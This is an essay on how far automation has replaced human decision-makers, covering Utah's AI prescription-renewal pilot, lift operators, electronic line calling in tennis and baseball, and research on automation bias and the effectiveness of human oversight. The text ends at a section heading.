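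Out of 1,000 requests in Utah's pilot, Doctronic's software would approve 720 and refer 280 to a doctor. The first doctor would question about 65 of the approvals, and neither doctor would be satisfied with about 22. Of the referrals, 87 would not need a doctor. Adam Oskowitz, the surgeon who co-founded Doctronic, said the company could tune the system to approve more. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the state's office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said it wasn't rushing to reduce it.

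The 91% figure is hard to judge. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and they were checking a recommendation instead of making a fresh decision. Aghion and Tirole's model implies that a doctor who approves quickly also agrees often. Utah's agreement with Doctronic listed how often physicians concurred as a benchmark but set no minimum. The state's later agreement with Nolla Health, which makes an acne app, requires at least 95%. Doctronic would meet that requirement only if a second opinion counted.

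After about three months, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system had found weaknesses, but the office thought these were unlikely to harm ordinary users. A clean record on this scale can't rule out a substantial risk. By the same 3/*n* rule as for accidental nuclear launches, 250 patients without serious harm would put the upper limit on the risk at 1.2% per patient. Another 1,000 patients without harm would lower that limit to 0.24%, which could still mean 24 serious injuries among 10,000 patients. A doctor was also checking every renewal, so the record partly reflects the doctors' work.

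The office had no strong evidence of benefit either, because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases. Doctronic says that 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States result from patients not taking their medicine, and it attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting prescriptions. The benefit of fixing even a small part of this might easily outweigh the harm from a few bad renewals. But the people who use an online service may be those who would have got their pills anyway.

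In July 2026, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* reported that Doctronic expected to move soon to fully automatic refills. Fierce Healthcare found that seven months into the pilot, every renewal still needed a doctor's approval. The agreement initially runs for 12 months from its signing in October 2025, and the state can extend it once for up to 12 more.

### The physicians' objections

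The Utah Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state on licensing doctors, learned of the pilot only after it had started. Eleven of its 14 members wrote to the state on 20 April 2026, asking it to suspend the pilot immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They argued that every refill requires a new clinical decision about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep refilling without one may stay on outdated treatment for years.

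The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials pointed out that the board's role was advisory and argued that the pilot already met the standard of care because a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal. That answers the objection only during phase one, since the later phases are meant to end physician review of every renewal. The officials also complained that the board members had written their letter outside a public meeting. Relations later improved, and the office set up a joint working group with the board.

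The board described what a careful doctor does at a renewal, but the state found in its May memorandum that clinicians covering for a colleague often approve refills from a queue with little review of recent tests, although it conceded that national data are thin. Pharmacists in Utah may already give a patient an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without asking the prescriber. If doctors usually approve renewals with so little review, the software doesn't have to be very good to match them.

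The officials weakened their own comparison slightly by acknowledging that a pharmacist may know the customer and that an emergency doctor can examine the patient. They also accepted that missing information matters most in long-term treatment, which is what Doctronic renews. A pharmacy database records which drugs a patient collected, but it doesn't show whether the patient's kidneys are failing or whether a hospital stopped one of the drugs last week.

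One remedy would be to require access to the patient's full medical record or, failing that, a free video appointment. The office rejected this because it would shut out people whose records Doctronic couldn't obtain and who didn't want the appointment. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. The office recommended instead that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or see a doctor, and record the reason if they declined. It thought a stricter rule would add little safety because the approved list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, though the list includes metformin, a diabetes drug for which the memorandum itself mentions kidney tests as relevant. The office also proposed requiring laboratory tests for patients taking any of three blood thinners or a diuretic on the list, and removing flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms.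 The state later dropped two drugs.

Other doctors have objected to what patients lose when no doctor sees them. In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gave the example of a patient who mentions a headache or a rash at a renewal. The chatbot also asks about side effects, so the question is whether it would recognise which headache matters. Doctors also let prescriptions expire to bring patients in for a check-up, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The check-up is a real benefit, but this practice works by threatening to cut off a medicine, and a patient who can't get an appointment may go without it. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Doctronic's AI for prescription renewals gets OK from Utah, stirs some debate* (2026) reports that Doctronic leaves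 it to the patient to tell the original prescriber about a renewal, which seems easy to fix.

Physicians disagree about automated renewals. The American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board in June to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight, and the Utah Academy of Family Physicians called human involvement necessary. Lance Downing, who practises at Stanford, told Managed Healthcare Executive that he didn't consider renewals a risky or even impressive task for software. He was more worried that poorer patients would get the chatbot while richer ones kept their doctors. Income alone probably doesn't explain the opposition, because although doctors have an interest in keeping work that only they may do, renewals are among their least popular and worst-paid tasks.

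### Licences for people and licences for software

Utah officials waived the state's own requirements but could not change federal law, and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Doctronic regards its software as practising medicine, which states regulate, rather than as a medical device, which the FDA regulates. This argument is convenient for the company, because a device that makes clinical decisions would normally need the kind of evidence required for IDx-DR. It also means the company is claiming to practise medicine without the training and examinations that a human doctor needs for a licence.

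In October 2026 Utah approved three more pilots, covering refills, acne treatment and physical therapy after childbirth, and announced outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). The acne pilot, run by Nolla, goes beyond renewals. Its software scores a patient's acne from photographs of the face and issues a first prescription for one of eight creams and gels. Physicians review the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance and the next 400 patients' afterwards, then check at least 10% each month (HealthDay, 2026, *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State*). Nolla met the licensing board before it launched, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews. Issuing a first prescription takes more authority than renewing one, but the risk is smaller here because the likely harm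 from these drugs is dry or peeling skin.

Other states have moved to reserve decisions for people. Since January 2025, California has required health insurers to have a licensed health professional make any decision to refuse care as medically unnecessary. In August 2025, Illinois barred AI from making therapeutic decisions in mental health treatment. Oregon has prohibited any "nonhuman entity" from using a nursing title since January 2026, according to Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*. About 40 states have passed some law on how far clinicians may use AI, by Holland & Knight's count. California's law covers refusals and leaves insurers free to approve treatment automatically, while Oregon's protects a title and doesn't by itself determine who must make a decision.

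By contrast, lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services. In Congress, Representative David Schweikert's Healthy Technology Act of 2025 would allow AI to qualify as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs. A system would need FDA authorisation and permission under state law to prescribe the drug, so a state could still require a human prescriber. If the bill passed, a company in a state that granted permission would no longer need a doctor's name on the prescription. An earlier version, introduced in 2023, did not advance.

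## Lift operators and sports officials: two cases in which resistance gave way

Utah plans to withdraw doctors from prescription renewals in stages. Building owners and sports leagues also reduced the human role in stages, over decades, but they went further. Lift operators have almost disappeared, and officials in professional tennis and baseball have lost the final say to cameras.

The World Economic Forum's *One. That's how many careers automation has eliminated* (2017) reports that the economist James Bessen looked at what had become of the occupations in the 1950 US census and found that only one, lift operator, had disappeared mostly because of automation.

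### When a lift could run itself

The first lift operators worked a rope or lever, stopped the car level with the floor by eye and opened the doors by hand. In 1886 the Boston engineer John Clark applied to patent a lift with two buttons, which the rider had to hold down until the car arrived. Andrew Coyle's 1891 design was much closer to a modern lift, according to Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*. It had a button for each floor, call buttons on the landings, and a metal band that moved in step with the car and stopped it at the chosen floor. A switch in the car's floor detected a passenger's weight and disabled the landing buttons, so the lift served one person or group at a time.

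This was fine in a private house, where another inventor, Cyprien Mailloux, expected "unskilled persons" to use his version, but it was useless in an office tower. If each group's trip takes a minute, including the car's journey to collect the next group, the lift carries 60 groups an hour, or perhaps 100 people. An operator who fills the car with 12 people and makes a round trip in three minutes carries 240 an hour.

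A busy building could do without operators only if its lifts could store several calls, answer them in a sensible order and divide the work between cars. At first, people did these tasks. In New York's Woolworth Building, according to *gearless traction elevator*, a dispatcher watched lamps that showed each car's position, and operators received a signal when they needed to stop. If a car was too close to stop in time, the dispatcher passed the call to the next one.

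The lift engineer Stephen Nichols, quoted on The Health Care Blog, dates electronic signal control to 1924, automatic doors to 1948 and the first operatorless lift to 1950, in the Atlantic Refining Building in Dallas. Houses had push-button lifts long before that, so he presumably means the first one fit for a large office building. If his dates are right, operatorless lifts weren't good enough for busy buildings until about 1950, and that explains most of the delay even without union opposition or passengers' fear.

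### Why operators stayed on

Passengers were nervous about lifts without operators. The lift historian Lee Gray says in Gizmodo that people walked into one, looked around and "walked right back out" to ask where the operator was. Elevator World's *The Same as It Was* lists passengers' confidence and the tasks that still needed a person among the reasons owners kept operators in increasingly automated lifts. Operators also announced floors, helped visitors find offices and kept an eye on who came in.

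The unions relied on that last duty. In a 1953 clipping in Pessimists Archive, the president of a union local with 4,000 operators and starters told tenants that operators could have prevented assaults, robberies and even murders in apartment buildings, and that automatic lifts wouldn't lower anyone's rent. He was probably right about the rent, but the owner decided whether to automate and kept the saving, unlike the clinics that bought Sedasys and saw the saving go to insurers.

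Some passengers remained afraid of automatic lifts after the operators were gone. A November 1963 report reproduced by Realtime 1960s describes young women in New York who refused to enter an empty car and waited for half a dozen other people, although police had no figures showing that automatic lifts had increased crime. Some newer buildings put television cameras in the cars. Owners could evidently remove operators while many passengers still disliked riding without them, perhaps because those passengers would otherwise have had to take the stairs.

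Building codes are a less convincing explanation. Early American rules were written for lifts with operators, and several states set a minimum age for the job, but it is hard to show that these rules kept operators in lifts that could run without them. New York State later required mirrors in self-service lifts in apartment buildings, so that people could check for a stranger before getting in.

### The strike that supposedly ended the job

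In September 1945, New York's lift operators, doormen and porters went on strike for several days. Gizmodo reports that the strike kept 1.5 million office workers from their jobs and cost the city $100 million in lost taxes, which seems high for a strike of less than a week. According to the popular story, this was when "everything changed", as Gizmodo puts it, and owners and the public embraced the automatic lift.

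The employment figures don't show a sudden change. These are the U.S. Census Bureau's counts of lift operators nationwide.

| Year | Operators | Change over the decade |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 13,000 | |
| 1910 | 25,000 | +92% |
| 1920 | 41,000 | +64% |
| 1930 | 68,000 | +66% |
| 1940 | 87,000 | +28% |
| 1950 | 97,000 | +11% |
| 1960 | 77,000 | −18% |
| 1970 | 37,000 | −52% |

The fall between 1950 and 1960 is measured from 94,000, the 1950 figure under the later classification. More lift operators were employed five years after the strike than five years before it, and their numbers fell most steeply in the 1960s.

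New York operators had also struck before without losing their jobs, at a time when owners could replace them with other operators but not yet with machines. *ELEVATOR MEN QUIT, N. Y. CLIMBS STAIRS* reports that soon after the First World War a union claiming more than 17,000 members walked out, and owners looked for replacements among women who had run the lifts during the war. *SKYSCRAPER STRIKE ENDS* (1934) records a union victory. In 1943 a walkout by 250 operators and mechanics stopped all 195 lifts at Rockefeller Center just as most of its 28,000 workers were about to go home, according to Pessimists Archive's *Thousands Walk as Strike Ties Up All Rockefeller Center Elevators*.

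The 1945 strike may still have started a decline in operators, because converting a building takes years and the effect would not yet show in a census five years later. New York did lose operators quickly. The union leader Thomas Shortman estimated that their number fell from 35,000 in 1950 to 10,000 in 1963. If his figures are right, the city had over a third of the country's operators in 1950 and lost 25,000 of them by 1963, while the national total fell by only 17,000 between 1950 and 1960. But New York also had tall buildings and well-paid operators, so owners there had good reason to convert even without a strike.

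Operators' wages probably explain more. Suppose a lift needs two operators to cover a long day, each costing $2,500 a year. A $25,000 conversion then pays for itself in five years, or in just over four if wages rise by a fifth. Developers of the many new office blocks of the 1950s had no conversion to pay for. A lift operator also carried a dozen people at a time, whereas a Tube driver carries several hundred, so the operator's wage per passenger was much higher. And each owner could automate a single building without widening a tunnel or asking a government for money.

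The best-supported account is therefore that lifts for busy buildings became fully automatic around 1950, and that owners adopted them as they built or modernised. The strike gave New York's owners another reason to install automatic lifts, but they would probably have done so anyway.

### How cameras call a line

Hawk-Eye, the best-known ball-tracking system in tennis, uses six to ten cameras around the court. In outline, it works like this:

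1. Each camera finds the ball in its picture, which fixes a straight line from the lens through the ball.
2. The lines from different cameras should cross at the ball, but small errors mean that they never quite do. The computer chooses the point with the smallest total squared distance from all of them.
3. It repeats this for each moment and fits a smooth path through the points.
4. From the path it estimates the patch of ground the ball touched. If any of that patch overlaps the line, the ball is in.

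The company reports an average error of 3.6 mm, against a ball 67 mm wide (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024, *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*). If the errors follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 4.5 mm, and a ball measured as 2 mm out has about a one in three chance of having been in. The chance falls to about 13% at 5 mm and about 1% at 10 mm. The graphic on the big screen therefore looks more certain than it should for the closest calls, though a line judge would do far worse on the same balls.

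### Tennis: from challenges to no line judges

Television replays were exposing officials' mistakes before players had any way to challenge them. Several wrong calls against Serena Williams in a 2004 US Open quarter-final were especially embarrassing. In March 2006 a tournament in Key Biscayne, Florida, became the first on the men's tour to let players challenge a call. Players got two or three challenges a set and kept a challenge if it succeeded. Up to nine line judges still made the first call, and the chair umpire still ran the match.

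Challenges corrected mistakes and also changed which ones officials made. Almog and colleagues compared 109 matches from before challenges were introduced with 589 from after, using Hawk-Eye's records to determine where each ball landed. When balls landed up to 20 mm out, officials wrongly called them in 8.6 percentage points more often after the change. When balls landed up to 20 mm inside the line, officials wrongly called them out 4.1 points less often.

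Officials seem to have preferred the mistake that was easier to correct. If a ball called in was really out, the point is usually over and the challenger wins it. If a ball called out was really in, the wrong call has already stopped the rally, and the umpire has to decide whether to award the point or replay it. Officials' overall accuracy on balls within 100 mm of the line didn't get worse, so there was no sign that they took less care because a machine would catch their errors.

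The men's tour tried full automation in 2017, at a tournament without line judges. In 2020 the US Open removed line judges from all but its two main courts to reduce the number of people on site during the pandemic, and the Australian Open removed them from every court in 2021. By then, players had spent about 15 years watching challenges overturn line judges' calls, and each overturned call was more evidence that the judges were unnecessary.

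Wimbledon followed in 2025, and players complained at once. Emma Raducanu said some calls were "very wrong", and Jack Draper also complained, according to The Indian Express' *Wimbledon joins US Open, Australian Open in introducing VAR-like technology*. A player's belief that a call was wrong isn't good evidence that it was, particularly when the player is judging from the other end of the court.

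The failure in Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova's match against Sonay Kartal was much clearer. Kartal hit a ball long, but the system made no call because someone had mistakenly switched it off on part of the court. The umpire ordered a replay of the point instead of awarding it to Pavlyuchenkova, who complained that the game had been "stolen" from her, though she won the match. The organisers blamed human error and removed the operators' ability to switch off the tracking. The system can also fail on many courts at once, whereas a line judge's mistake affected only one. In June 2026 a fault stopped play on every court in the qualifying rounds, the second disruption that week, according to a Reuters report in Arriyadiyah (2026).

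Wimbledon kept electronic line calling and did not bring back the line judges. It added a visual signal to the scoreboards because spectators had struggled to hear the automated calls, according to Infobae's *Wimbledon introducirá el videoarbitraje en seis pistas en 2026* (2026). It also introduced video review on six courts, which the club said followed feedback on electronic line calling, as ETV Bharat's *Wimbledon 2026* (2026) reports. Players can now request unlimited reviews of the chair umpire's judgements, such as whether the ball bounced twice, but they cannot request reviews of the electronic line calls.

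The French Open still uses line judges. Officials can inspect the mark the ball leaves on clay, but that alone doesn't explain the decision, since other clay tournaments have adopted electronic calling. The federation's president has defended keeping officials as a matter of principle. France's tennis officials also seem to have faced less pressure from television than those at tournaments where a replay is the only evidence.

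### Baseball: the umpire first and the machine last

When a batter doesn't swing, the home-plate umpire calls the pitch a strike if it passed through the strike zone and a ball if it didn't. Three strikes put the batter out and four balls send him to first base. Since the start of the 2026 season, Major League Baseball players have been able to challenge these calls.

Under the rules in MLB (2025), only the batter, pitcher or catcher may challenge a call, and must do so immediately and without help from the bench. Each team starts with two challenges, keeps any that succeed, and gets one in each extra inning if it has none left. Twelve Hawk-Eye cameras track the pitch, and the result appears on the scoreboard about 15 seconds after a challenge. The umpire cannot overrule the result. An unchallenged call stands even if the camera data show it was wrong.

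The league had to define a strike before a machine could call one. The rulebook describes a three-dimensional zone above the plate that depends on the batter's stance. The automated zone is a flat rectangle over the middle of the plate, 17 inches wide and extending from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's height. For a six-foot batter, that is about 19.4 to 38.5 inches off the ground. *Inside Baseball* (2026), a study of how the system developed, calls this choice "far from inevitable".

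Players made 10,557 challenges in the first regular season, or 4.35 a game, according to KSL's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*. Of these, 54% succeeded. Catchers won 59% of their challenges, batters 49% and pitchers 40%. Among umpires who faced more than 100 challenges, the share of challenged calls overturned ranged from 42% to 66%.

None of these figures is the umpires' error rate, because players challenge calls that look wrong to them. CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors* reported that players challenged about 2.6% of ball and strike calls in the first three weeks. The machine overturned 54% of those, or about 1.4% of all ball and strike calls.

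Players also have to ration their challenges. A challenge is worthwhile when its chance of success exceeds *V* / (*G* + *V*), where *G* is the gain from overturning the call and *V* is what the lost challenge would have been worth later in the game. This rule has the same form as the one for firing a Phalanx gun. Early in the game *V* is high, so a player should be fairly sure the call was wrong. In the last inning an unused challenge may soon be worth nothing, so a challenge that will probably fail can still make sense. The season's results fit this well, with players winning 61% of challenges in the first three innings and 40% in the ninth.

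The machine has probably influenced many calls that nobody challenged. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, studied more than four million pitches and found that umpires' effective zone moved towards the automated one in 2026, further than earlier trends predicted. Umpires miscalled 19.9% of ordinary fastballs near the edge that year, against an average of 27.1% in 2015–2025. Nearly all the improvement came from calling fewer strikes on pitches outside the zone. For changeups, a slower pitch, umpires also wrongly called more balls on pitches inside it. The league introduced the new zone and the challenges together, so the study can't separate their effects.

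After a reversal, umpires tended to adjust their calls near the same edge of the strike zone, but the effect had faded by their next game. The Philadelphia catcher J.T. Realmuto said umpires especially dislike being overturned by less than a tenth of an inch. They have a point, because a tenth of an inch (2.5 mm) is less than the average error Hawk-Eye reports for tennis. If the baseball system is about as accurate, some of those reversals replace one uncertain call with another.

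### What the umpires' union agreed to

MLB began trials of automated umpiring in July 2019. That December the umpires' union accepted a five-year contract in which it agreed to cooperate in developing and testing an automated system, and to assist if the commissioner chose to use it in the major leagues, according to unnamed sources in an Associated Press report carried by Courthouse News. The league then tested the system in the minor leagues for years. Shortly before the contract expired, Blum (2024) reported in *MLB will test robot umpires at 13 spring training ballparks* that the league still needed an agreement with the union for major-league use.

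Major League Baseball and the umpires' union reached another five-year deal in December 2024, which the union called "a fair contract" in *MLB reaches new CBA agreement with Umpires Association*. These contracts settled pay and technology together, so it is hard to tell what the umpires' cooperation cost the league. The league tested the challenge system in spring training in 2025, and a committee of six owners, four players and one umpire voted on it that September. All six owners and three of the four players voted for it, according to SuperTalk.

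Many players and fans shared the umpires' preference for a limited system. MLB's commissioner said that players strongly favoured challenges over automating every pitch. Some have skills to protect, such as catchers, who spend years learning to receive a pitch so that it looks like a strike. *The MLB’s Automated Ball-Strike System* (2025) points out that full automation would make this skill worthless. *Inside Baseball* reports that 47% of fans preferred challenges, 30% human umpires alone and 23% full automation.

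South Korea's baseball league automated every ball and strike call in 2024, so technical limits don't explain why MLB automated only some of them. Korean umpires hear the machine's call through an earpiece and announce it, while American umpires still decide most pitches.

American baseball's challenge system may not be permanent. Tennis also began with challenges, which built up a public record of human mistakes and made the move to full automation easier. Baseball's challenges will do the same, with more than 5,000 calls overturned a year. But tennis players had no skill like the catcher's pitch framing to lose, and line judges had no union with a contract to negotiate, so baseball could keep its current system for a long time.

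### What came before each change

Flight engineers lost their place in the cockpit after two-pilot jets had years of accident records. The table shows whether each of the other jobs has a comparable record, along with three other conditions that might lead people to stop resisting automation.

| Job | Public record of human error | Trial in real use | Cost shock | Bargain with the workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
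| Lift operators | Limited | Yes, in homes and small buildings | Yes, wages and strikes | Little sign of one |
| Tennis line judges | Yes | Yes, from 2006 | Yes, the pandemic | Little sign of one |
| Baseball umpires | Yes | Yes, from 2019 | No | Yes |
| Metro drivers | Yes | Yes, on many lines | In London, the pandemic | In Paris |
| Second airline pilots | Yes | Only in simulators | No | No |
| Sentencing judges | Yes | Yes, with risk scores | No | No |
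| People who order nuclear launches | Limited | No | No | No |
| Physicians | Yes | Yes, for some tasks | No | Rarely |

A public record of human error doesn't seem to be enough to end resistance to automation. Researchers showed in 1974 that judges gave very different sentences on identical files, and American judges still pass sentence. In baseball, umpires' errors were on television every night. According to MLB figures reported in CBS News' *MLB approves robot umpires as part of challenge system next season*, 61.5% of ejections in 2024 involved arguments about balls and strikes.

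It also matters whose errors are on record. In tennis, the record mostly showed a machine correcting people's errors. By contrast, the accident record for airline pilots includes 51 flights that a second pilot saved, and the false nuclear alarms of 1979 and 1980 are remembered because officers recognised that their screens were wrong.

Trials were easier in sport because a wrong call affects a point or a pitch, and a league can try a system in its minor competitions first. There is no comparable low-stakes way to test an automated response to a nuclear attack. Courts and hospitals have held real trials, but mostly of software that advises a person, and these provide little evidence about what would happen if the software decided without that person.

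A bargain may reduce resistance more than either of these, though the evidence is thin. RATP moved Line 1's drivers to other work when it automated the line, and baseball's umpires kept their jobs and still make the first call. Washington's transit agency and Utah's AI office announced their plans first and then faced objections from a union and a licensing board.

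## Whether the person who remains still decides

Drivers, pilots, judges and doctors have kept a formal authority that lift operators and line judges lost, but for some of them it may be only formal. Once Utah's prescription pilot program reaches its last phase, most renewals will carry the name of a doctor who never saw them. If many of the surviving jobs are like this, institutions are putting people's names on decisions without using their judgment.

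### Four signs of effective authority

The easiest sign to measure is how often the person overrides the machine, and regulators look at it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policy documents, including laws and guidelines. Some of the European and British guidance warns that if reviewers agree with an algorithm too often, the decision should count as fully automated. But a careful reviewer of a good system will also nearly always agree with it, and a reviewer who overrode it at random would pass this test.

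It matters more whether the overrides improve the outcome. Let *m* be the share of cases the machine gets right, *c* the share of its errors that the person corrects, and *s* the share of its correct answers that the person spoils. The person changes overall accuracy by

(1 − *m*)*c* − *ms*

Suppose the machine is right 95% of the time, and the reviewer corrects half of its errors but wrongly changes one in twenty of its correct answers. The corrections add 2.5 percentage points and the mistakes subtract 4.75, so accuracy falls to 92.75%. To improve accuracy, this reviewer would have to be more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. With a machine that is right 99% of the time, the threshold rises to 99 times. This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, so a doctor who catches a few dangerous mistakes but makes some needless referrals may still be worth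 having.

The third sign is whether the person has enough time and information. A president with a few minutes to decide has little of either. Extra time is of limited use to a reviewer who sees only the machine's own summary. The Jubilee line driver at Finchley Road, however, needed only a glance because he could see something the equipment had not detected. Judges also see things that risk software lacks data on, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that irrelevant cues and fatigue also affect judges' predictions.

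The final question is whether the person could do the task unaided. A family doctor who can't read a retinal photograph can't tell a good automated reading from a bad one, so the doctor's signature would add nothing to the diagnosis.

### What radiologists did with wrong advice

The best-known experiment on this is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), in which Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category, and what those rates imply for the 40 test mammograms as a whole.

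| Readers | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | All 40, at those rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The suggestions alone were right in 28 of 40 cases, or 70%. Only the most experienced radiologists beat that, by about one percentage point. The other two groups did worse than the suggestions alone, because they followed most of the wrong suggestions and rejected about a fifth of the right ones.

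These numbers are probably too pessimistic for a real clinic. The system was fake, and it was wrong in 30% of the test cases. *Augmentation or erosion*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, praises the design but cautions against applying the figures directly to practice. A more accurate tool would give readers fewer wrong suggestions to follow, but also less reason to stay suspicious.

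A newer and smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine readers assess 20 brain scans with and without AI. Where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan "unremarkable" 19 times in 30 without AI and 7 times in 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so 19 times in 30 either way. With so few readers, this is weak evidence that experience fully protects against the bias, and other work suggests that it doesn't. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong AI advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable, and that experts were affected too.

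Officials have a mixed record of catching algorithms' errors. Green cites research on London police who used live facial recognition and judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. But he also cites an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. American judges often depart from risk scores, so they have effective authority, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found little evidence on when their overrides help.

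### Bainbridge's ironies

If experience protects people from bad advice, it matters where the next generation will get it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation tends to destroy the skill it relies on. Her examples came mostly from process plants, such as chemical works. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the operator whatever remains, which includes taking over when something goes wrong. Several problems follow:

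1. Skills fade without use. An expert who has spent years monitoring may take over as a beginner, when the plant is already misbehaving and needs someone better than average.
2. It takes time to understand what a process is doing. Operators of manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but an emergency allows no such preparation.
3. Even a motivated person can't keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour.
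4. The computer is there because it decides faster and better than the operator, so the operator can't check its decisions as it makes them. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task".

Lisanne Bainbridge concluded in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that the most reliable systems may need the greatest spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. She worried that early automated plants were relying on people who had learned to run them by hand, and that later operators would lack this knowledge. At one plant, managers had to be there on the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

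Washington's metro operators face the first problem when the protection system fails and they have to drive without it. But a train can usually stop, and Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap. An aircraft can't stop in flight, so pilots need regular practice at flying manually, in a simulator if not in the aircraft.

The claim that monitoring is impossible applies best to a person who repeats the machine's calculation on the same data. It goes too far if it covers every kind of check. In 1983, Stanislav Petrov rejected a satellite alarm without recalculating anything, because the attack it reported made no sense to him.

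### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, has a semi-automatic mode, in which it won't fire until an operator authorises it, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017) draws on his more than 35 years of work with the system as an engineering psychologist.

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*. The Patriot had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars, and the equipment that should have identified it as friendly had failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. British investigators thought that if the crew had waited, the system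 would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

Commanders then ordered launchers onto standby so that they could check again before anything fired, but left the system in automatic mode. Later, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. In automatic mode a ready launcher fires, and one launched an interceptor. There was no ballistic missile to hit, and the interceptor homed in on a US Navy F-18 and killed the pilot. The director had effective authority in the sense that his order changed the outcome, but he didn't realise that he was consenting to fire.

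*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that American Patriots fired at 11 targets in the war, of which nine were Iraqi missiles and two, or 18%, were friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, compared the nine missiles with some 41,000 coalition flights. The error rate was only about one shootdown per 20,500 flights, but enemy missiles were so rare that the errors still made up a large share of the firings. Most nuclear alarms are false for the same reason. The low error rate also meant that operators had to doubt a system they had almost never seen fail.

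After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army reduced its Patriot crews' experience and training, and taught them to react quickly and trust the system. Hawley calls an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew a "de facto fully automated system". In a briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that some of the skills officers needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied". This resembles Bainbridge's argument, although the Army blamed 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles, which is not quite the same as blaming automation.

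After a Patriot unit shot down the F-18, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This gave the Air Force a real veto, and Patriots fired no more missiles in that war. But ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission, so the veto also largely removed the defence against them. Hawley says it was lucky that there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot down.

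### Who takes the blame

An Army board recommended an official reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight, since the Patriot crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes the position the director was in. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", as summarised by EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. The operator may have had very little control over what happened.

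Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police arrested a man based on a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the software and the police chief blamed the officers for a poor investigation, though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong about 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated properly, but they hadn't chosen to buy the software.

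Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. The American Forces Press Service (2004) reported that US Central Command found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado, and that nobody was disciplined or charged. Utah's promise not to discipline named prescribers keeps them from taking the blame for an automated system's errors, but it also removes one of the reasons for naming them.

### When a human makes a bad system acceptable

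Green's larger complaint is that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. An agency that wants to use an unreliable algorithm can justify it by pointing to the person who checks it. If that person can't catch the errors, they still affect the public, who have been falsely assured that the check works. The agency can also praise the software's accuracy when promoting the scheme, then call it only a second opinion when someone complains.

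Green's main example is *Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult risk scores but not base a sentence on them. He replies that a score is pointless unless it can change decisions, and that if it does change them, it needs to be good enough to do so. This is a little unfair to the court, since a score can be one of several factors without determining the sentence, though that limit is hard to enforce.

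He would require agencies to justify the algorithm itself, with evidence that the proposed human check works, and to obtain public review and approval before using it. He would accept full automation only for decisions that need little discretion and have a trustworthy algorithm.

### The SCHUFA ruling

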